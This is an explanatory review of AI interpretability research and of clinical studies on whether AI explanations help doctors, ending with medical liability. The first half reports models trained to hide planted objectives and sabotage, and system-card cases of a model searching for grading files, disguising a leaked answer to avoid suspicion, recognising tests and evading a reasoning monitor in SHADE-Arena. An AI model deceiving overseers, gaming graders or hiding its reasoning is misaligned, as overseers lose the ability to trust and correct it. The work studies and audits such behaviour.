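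The team ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after this training and compared the activity of 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most affected misbehaviour without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

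Steering in both directions is much better evidence than a correlation, and later work mostly supports the finding. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar features in the downloadable Llama and Qwen models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features for a helpful assistant became less active after the bad training and also affect behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any bad training and compared its interventions with random ones, so the persona can't just be a by-product of the training. However, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features that changed most had no apparent connection with misbehaviour.

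Researchers did not need the features to find this fault, because they already knew about it from the model's answers. A reader of the training data would also have seen much of the bad advice immediately, and a reasoning model's chain of thought sometimes explicitly mentioned a "bad boy persona". The repair did not require the features either. Training a model corrupted by insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to about 0.1%.

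The stronger case for features is as an early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the misalignment score was still zero at 5%, so the feature was detecting bad data, which a check of the data might also have caught. A better example is a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet the feature was more active, and other tests found more deception.

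Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, improved the search. A feature can become more active without causing anything, so they estimated how much each one contributed to a particular answer:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activations at one token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the answer is probable. A large positive δ means the feature is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. This is attribution applied to features instead of pixels. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt and subtracted the result for a good answer from the result for a bad answer to the same prompt.

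The researchers tested this method on 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on false health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, steering confirmed more of the method's top 100 features than of the top 100 chosen by change in activity. The method ranked the same feature first for both models. This feature responded to heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Few people reading the two sets of answers would have guessed that they shared a cause. Someone had to sort the answers into good and bad first, so the method explains a fault that people have already found by reading.

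### Searching for a planted goal

The main evidence on finding faults that nobody has described comes from auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. The model in that game had learned to exploit its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the developers taught the model about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as giving recipes of any kind higher scores if they include chocolate, and then trained it not to admit its objective.

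Four teams investigated. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The training data alone might have been enough, since the model had learned the biases from documents that described them, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it is often taken to be. Marks, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the model sometimes reveals the objective if it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, a trick that needs no analysis of activations.

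AI agents later played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, though, so these rates may be too high.

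Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3. It exploited even biases held out of the later training, which suggests it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Having the model write the user's next message no longer worked as an auditing technique. One feature of the original Llama model was active when the new model mentioned a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or recommended a film. This is impressive, but the researchers knew what to look for, and in ordinary text the feature mostly responds to technical subjects such as chemistry. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

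Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison that the first game lacked. They produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering users, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. These are some of the results:

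| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The agent dictates the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs. They did well only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them, and otherwise were no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and steering towards honesty was harmful because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

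Interpretability did have successes. In one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 when it also had features, but it found the bias in 15 with each of two output-based tools. In another model, features pointed to competitive programming, which was close to the model's hidden habit of faking solutions to coding tests. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles, though a stronger agent might have followed the clue.

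The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents about it were the easiest to audit. No tool helped much with the hardest group, which had been trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark does not test that approach.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and wrongly accused neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the result is little evidence that auditors could catch a model like the one in the auditing game.

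### Are simpler methods as good?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing them on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Such probes can also screen requests for misuse.

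Researchers can name and label harmful intent in advance, so the task suited probes. The result leaves open whether autoencoders are better at finding faults that nobody has named. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined uses closer to finding such faults, including detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. The blog post *Methodological disaster zone* adds that training an autoencoder is more art than science.

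It is also unclear whether the features are real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Accurately reconstructing activations is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a network uses.

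Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had a better experience with autoencoders, and say they made faster progress than with simpler ways of analysing activations. Autoencoder features can also help people read data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied them to the training data of Tulu-3, a language model, and found that maths questions in a certain format triggered the phrase "I hope it is correct". A search for repeated phrases would probably have found this too, but only if someone had thought to try it.

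Most of these audits involved planted faults. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that arise naturally. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users, edit the prompt and measure what changed. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, only 1 of 30 answers had the error, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

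The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could use one of three tools for reading activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model that answers questions about activations, or a model that describes them in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Two other companies' models did no better with the tools, and a night of automated attempts to find better settings didn't help either. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The descriptions in words included that connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

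Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because narrow training leaves a concept in the activations that would not normally be there. The cause of a natural fault is often an ordinary part of the prompt. They also re-examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, such as a model answering an English question in Russian because of badly prepared training data. Older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, usually named the published cause within three guesses.

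This is the most damaging result for the claim that interpretability helps with debugging, because it compares the tools with an intelligent reader of the same transcript. The study has two important limits. The tools could only read activations, not steer the model, because steering would have come close to running the experiment. The study also included only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain, so anyone with access to the model could have tried the edit instead of using the tools. Interpretability would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, such as when checking whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

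### What developers report about their own models

Developers now use internal evidence for these questions. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating, and flagged training transcripts in which their activity was in the top 1%. Another model grouped the transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded, though the search commands were also visible in the transcript.

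In another case, the model had to delete files but had no tool for it, because of a mistake in the exercise, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, and a reviewer who saw only the finished work would have had little reason to object. But a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model planned it, which made Anthropic worry that rewarding the solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

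An active feature can be a sign that the model represents an action as dangerous, without causing the action. While the model searched for credentials, features for security risks and for persisting after failure were both active. When researchers amplified a feature for unsafe code in the same situation, the model refused to continue more often. Suppressing that feature also reduced the search, but the model then tried ordinary methods.

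Steering also showed that amplifying calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Amplifying frustration had the opposite effect. Nobody is likely to have guessed this from transcripts, and it could help engineers who want to change the behaviour. But when Anthropic tried to explain why later training had made some faults more common, it struggled to find an internal cause. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked in some cases, because the data had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

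Later system cards still rely on internal evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that its activations indicated it recognised these actions as transgressive. The model also didn't always mention in its reasoning when it recognised a test. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding exercises with a high risk of cheating contained hidden signs that the model knew it was being graded. Such findings depend on the probes and features being right, and there is no independent record of what a model "knew" to check them against.

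### Can the chain of thought serve as the explanation?

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and sometimes it reveals the fault directly. In one session in the Anthropic card, Claude Mythos Preview saw the answer to its task in a database. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, and it wrote in its reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were also active, but a reader of the reasoning didn't need them. Features were more useful for judging whether the model had meant to find the answer. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

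Researchers usually test whether such reasoning is faithful by planting a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If removing the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often fail to mention it. Training can help, but perhaps only narrowly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 method from Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues also studied reasoning models themselves. They found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the chain of thought available, and some chains that were plainly unfaithful.

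The researchers also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The models improved a good deal, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. But a different model trained on the same records predicted the changes just as well, so the models had apparently learned about their behaviour from the records, without any special access to their own workings. The researchers also trained them to write free-form explanations, which helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often false.

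A chain of thought can help catch misbehaviour even if it isn't a complete explanation. In SHADE-Arena, a test that Anthropic uses, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model monitors its work and reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the most room to reason, it mentioned the secret task in nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught every successful attempt. Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning stayed on the ordinary task, and the model completed the secret one undetected about 4–5% of the time.

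That is still a low rate, and the instructions told the model to hide what it was doing. But the trend is bad for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An engineer who doubts a chain of thought can remove the suspected cause and run the model again, but a radiologist reading one beside a scan usually cannot.

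## Do explanations help doctors catch a wrong prediction?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan usually has only the scan, the patient's notes and whatever explanation comes with the prediction to go on. The explanation is meant to help the doctor accept good advice and reject bad advice by showing the reasons for it. But if explanations make all advice more persuasive, they could worsen overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

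### What an explanation has to change

Suppose an AI suggests one diagnosis per patient, and only one diagnosis is correct. Let p be the share of patients for whom the AI is right. The doctor follows a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice. When overriding wrong advice, the doctor finds the correct diagnosis with probability r. The doctor's accuracy is then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)·r.

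The term p·a covers patients for whom the doctor accepts right advice. The rest of the formula covers patients for whom the doctor rejects wrong advice and then gets the diagnosis right. Rejecting right advice or accepting wrong advice always leads to an error, so neither adds to the total.

Explanations are meant to help doctors accept more of an AI's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, but an explanation that is merely persuasive makes them accept more of both. Suppose one raises the share of correct predictions that doctors accept from 70% to 80%, and the share of wrong predictions they accept from 40% to 60%. Suppose also that doctors who reject a wrong prediction reach the right answer 60% of the time. If the AI is right for 80% of patients, the explanation raises the doctors' accuracy from 63.2% to 68.8%. If the AI is right for only 40%, the explanation lowers their accuracy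 from 49.6% to 46.4%. It improves accuracy only when the AI is right for more than about 55% of patients.

So the same explanation can look helpful or harmful depending on how often the AI is wrong in the test. Even in the favourable case, the explanation raises the share of wrong advice the doctor follows from 40% to 60%, which average accuracy hides. A test with no wrong advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, which reduces the formula to a. Anything that made them follow advice more often would have improved their score. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects.

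### A fault in plain sight

The most direct test of whether explanations help is a study published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately faulty models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are outside the lungs and irrelevant to pneumonia.

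The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows how far it changed in percentage points:

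| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so even that small gain could be chance. A moderate benefit is still possible, but a full recovery is very unlikely, even though the fault was visible in the heatmaps. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, and probably few of them have had much practice at either.

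Specialists did no better in a smaller experiment. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes in 18 photographs of faces, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw saliency maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth with the predictions. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of them. On those, the AI's advice lowered accuracy by 20.5 percentage points with explanations and 21.3 without. Confidence fell further in the group with explanations, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough to prevent the drop in accuracy.

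### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

With a heatmap, the doctor has to work out what mattered about the highlighted area. The model in Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, instead names the visual features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles, and outlines them on the picture. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin lesions, half of them melanomas, with only the AI's diagnosis to help. About three weeks later they saw the same pictures in the same order, with explanations as well.

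The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an extra correct answer each. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, practice or memory could account for part of the rise. Chanda and colleagues think memory had little effect because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the research they cite for this concerns radiology. Among the 25 dermatologists tested on site with better eye-tracking equipment, the rise from 84.0% to 86.3% was not statistically significant.

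The result is encouraging, but it shows little about whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because the headline figure combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. The eye-tracking data suggest that the explanations also took effort to use. When dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their eyes stopped at an average of 19.6 points without explanations and 22.7 with them.

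### Better reasoning or just better advice?

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. A control group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

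Compared with the control group, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with the chain of thought, 5.0 higher with the single diagnosis and 2.5 higher with the list. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

But the groups didn't receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, while the first item on its list was right in only 65%. With a at about 0.9 and b at about 0.3, the formula estimates that raising p from 0.75 to 0.80 adds roughly 1 to 4.5 points, depending on r, compared with the chain of thought's total advantage of 7.2 points over the single diagnosis.

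The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which all three formats were correct or all three were incorrect, in both diagnosis and explanation. The advantage of the chain of thought disappeared: accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% in the control group. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases probably remained, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. A regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still showed an advantage for the chain of thought.

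How often the radiologists followed the advice is more informative. The ranges in this table arise because the figures differ according to whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |

The chain of thought seems to have made radiologists slightly more willing to accept correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice than they were with almost no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which suggests they weren't checking the reasoning carefully. The list did worst, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. However,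 the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases sometimes differed between formats.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want to discourage asking models to give users reasons. They argue that a chain of thought resembles human deliberation, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer, and so makes the system look like an authority worth deferring to. Spitzer's experiment doesn't support that fear, because a chain of thought did not make the radiologists follow wrong advice more often. It also doesn't support the idea that written reasoning protects against errors.

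### The effect of citations

Citations differ from the other explanations because a doctor can check them against something outside the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical texts for relevant passages before a language model answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

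The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers with citations. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the gain may come from the answers alone and not the citations, and some of it perhaps from thinking about each question twice.

Physicians who disagreed with CORA changed their answers more often when they judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 76.9% of the time with such a passage and 34.0% of the time without one. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions with such a passage, compared with 23 of 25 without one.

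The second comparison is alarming, but it rests on 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to agree with it might have given higher ratings.

Trusting the citations was still reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Passages can mislead when they cover the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems like CORA should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

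### Do some kinds of explanation work better?

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Attributions, mostly heatmaps, appeared in 37 studies, example-based explanations in 11 and concept-based ones in 6. They conclude that attributions mainly improve clinicians' opinions of a system, while examples and concepts are more promising for improving their decisions.

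The case against attributions is fairly strong, because it comes from some of the better studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and when the heatmaps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was a mistake 31% of the time. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast images became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In a third, 45 physicians in an emergency department were given an accurate model and its heatmaps during routine work, and they did not change their diagnoses at all.

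The evidence for the alternatives is weaker. The best study of example-based explanations compared counterfactuals (altered images) with LIME and LRP. Its 118 participants understood and trusted the counterfactuals more, but they were not medical experts. In a study with 16 readers, diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the system showed similar past cases. Another study, with 10 readers, reported better diagnoses when the system presented arguments for and against a diagnosis.

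In the largest study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians in six hospitals judged explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful about three-quarters of the time. These ratings don't show whether the explanations improved their decisions. Research on prostate MRI allows a closer comparison between attributions and concepts. Ten radiologists in one study rated attributions poorly and were no better at detecting lesions with them. In a separate study, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on concepts. However, in a study with six clinicians, concept scores and typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

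Ud Din and colleagues think examples help because the doctor has to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted region. That is plausible, and the melanoma result, which involved named features, fits the more hopeful view of concepts. But the review rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the typical study had about ten clinicians. Its ranking should be tested in larger comparisons before anyone uses it to choose a product.

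### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of 33 physicians and medical students agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, but 50% trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation formats tested. With the format they rated best, a box around the suspected area and a written report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

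The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows the same gap on a larger scale. It sorted the studies that explicitly measured each outcome by what they found:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed or no effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| They trust the system more | 33 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| They find the explanation useful | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
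| Their decisions improve | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| They avoid following wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figure for decisions overstates how much explanations help. The review counts the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a success for explanations, although almost all of it came from the AI's predictions. Only six studies explicitly tested what happens when the model is wrong. In one of the two with a negative result, clinicians followed 86% of the AI's deliberately wrong predictions. The review left out a larger experiment with 92 radiologists because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced overreliance on the AI.

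Doctors' own reports are a poor guide to how an explanation affects them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment where 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI's suggestion significantly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation, a simple list of the most important features, had no further influence. There was no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanation was and whether it had changed their prescriptions. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

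Research beyond imaging is just as mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 53 studies that examined explanations or statements of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported extra mental effort or overreliance, so at least seven reported both.

### The argument from false reassurance

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of individual predictions offer doctors false hope. A heatmap may show that a model used a certain part of a lung, but not whether it responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a peculiarity of the scanner. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever a good radiologist would have looked for there, so a highlight in the right place seems to confirm the prediction even if the model used something irrelevant, such as the hospital markings that earlier X-ray models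 used. Ghassemi and her co-authors thought that thorough testing on varied groups of patients would protect people better, and that explanations were better suited to developers looking for general faults.

Doctors already often use treatments without knowing how they work, because there is good evidence that the treatments are effective. The philosopher Alex London makes this point, and *“Just” accuracy?* concedes it, though the paper defends explanations on grounds of fairness. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the view that health professionals care more about reliable information than about how a system produced it. Ghassemi has since joined Afroogh and colleagues in proposing that qualified experts certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

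A common reply is that all explanations simplify, but a doctor looking at a heatmap has no guide to when it fails. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that the ideal gas law ignores a great deal about real gases and still helps people understand them. The comparison is weak because physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the law fails.

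Test results describe how a model performs across a population, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. Any signal that separates right predictions from wrong ones would help, and CORA's citations did this to a useful degree. An explanation can do this only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong, and the doctor notices the difference and acts on it. Jabbour's heatmaps for the biased models did look different, highlighting the wrong parts of the body, but the clinicians' accuracy barely recovered.

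The argument that explanations falsely reassure doctors is therefore convincing for heatmaps, where the better experiments mostly support it. It is less convincing for evidence that a doctor can check independently, because nobody has yet tested such evidence properly. Chanda and colleagues describe an experiment that they did not run in their CORA study. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, sources that only match its topic, sources that contradict it, or no sources. Doctors' decisions would then show whether they can tell when a source really supports an answer and when it only appears to.

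## Who answers when a medical AI causes harm, and what does an explanation change?

Someone may have to answer for a wrong prediction even if no doctor could have caught it. In an invented case, a man arrives at a hospital with symptoms of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could limit the damage if the cause is a clot, but could make it much worse if the cause is a bleed in the brain. A neural network analyses his CT scan and detects no bleed. The radiologist agrees, and the doctors give him the drug. But both missed a small bleed, which then grows and leaves him permanently disabled.

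He could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the company that developed the network, and he might ask why a regulator let the hospital use it. Details vary between countries, but the claims generally look like this:

| Who | What the patient has to show | What an explanation of the network could add |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent colleague would have acted differently, and this would have prevented the injury | Little, unless it was on the screen at the time |
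| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital chose or supervised the software carelessly | Evidence of a fault that the hospital knew about or should have found |
| Developer | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the injury | A possible reason for the miss |
| Regulator | Patients can rarely win damages from it | Grounds for restricting or recalling the software |

### What the patient has to prove

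The radiologist is liable if she breached the standard of care, meaning she fell short of what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Expert witnesses usually look at the scan and judge whether she should have seen the bleed. An analysis of the network run a year later has little bearing on that question, because she didn't have it when she read the scan. An explanation on her screen would matter more, but this software found nothing, so a display that outlines suspected bleeds would have shown her only the scan.

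The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it bought software that nobody had tested on patients like its own, or ignored earlier complaints. Purchasing records, local test results and incident reports are the obvious evidence. An explanation would matter if the hospital's engineers had already found that the network relied on a shortcut, such as a scanner's mark on the image, and the hospital kept using the network.

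One missed bleed does not prove that the developer's product is defective, since every detector misses some. An explanation might point to a general fault behind the miss, but an expert would have to confirm that fault by editing the scan and running the same version of the network on the edited scan, as with the horse detector.

The patient also has to prove causation. Suppose a correct alert would have had a 0.7 probability of leading the radiologist to see the bleed, and withholding the drug would then have had a 0.8 probability of preventing the injury. The chance that a correct alert would have spared him is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which just meets the usual civil standard in American courts, "more likely than not". If the first probability were 0.6, the result would be 0.48 and the claim would fail. Courts seldom multiply probabilities explicitly, but they have to consider both steps. The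 first step depends on the radiologist and the second on the disease, so even a perfect explanation of the network would not establish whether either would have happened.

### How jurors judge the radiologist

There is little public case law on injuries from diagnostic AI, and malpractice claims often settle confidentially. Most of the evidence about how American juries might react therefore comes from experiments with invented lawsuits.

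Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some versions didn't mention AI. In the others, the researchers varied whether the AI caught the abnormality or also missed it, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

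Study participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had caught it. In that case, 72.9% held her liable, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology AI software. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates.

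A made-up example shows why error rates are relevant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 scans without a bleed. Only 45 of its 140 alerts are correct (32%), so a radiologist who looks carefully and dismisses an alert will usually be right. A juror who hears only that the software caught this particular bleed can't know that. The software also reports no bleed in 860 scans and is wrong about 5 of them (0.6%), so a radiologist also has good reason to accept a negative result. Error rates like these come from testing, and a juror can use them without knowing how the network works.

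The same researchers, with others, published a follow-up study of the radiologist's routine in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario, in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged and a clot-dissolving drug made it worse. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* gives the results for 282 mock jurors. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care. When she looked both before and after seeing the AI's result, about 53% thought so, although she missed the same bleed in both cases.

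Neither experiment tested explanations, so we can only guess how they would affect jurors. A heatmap centred on the bleed might make the miss look inexcusable, while one centred on the skull might make dismissing the alert look reasonable.

### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether a professional can check the software's advice helps to determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from the rules for devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

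1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

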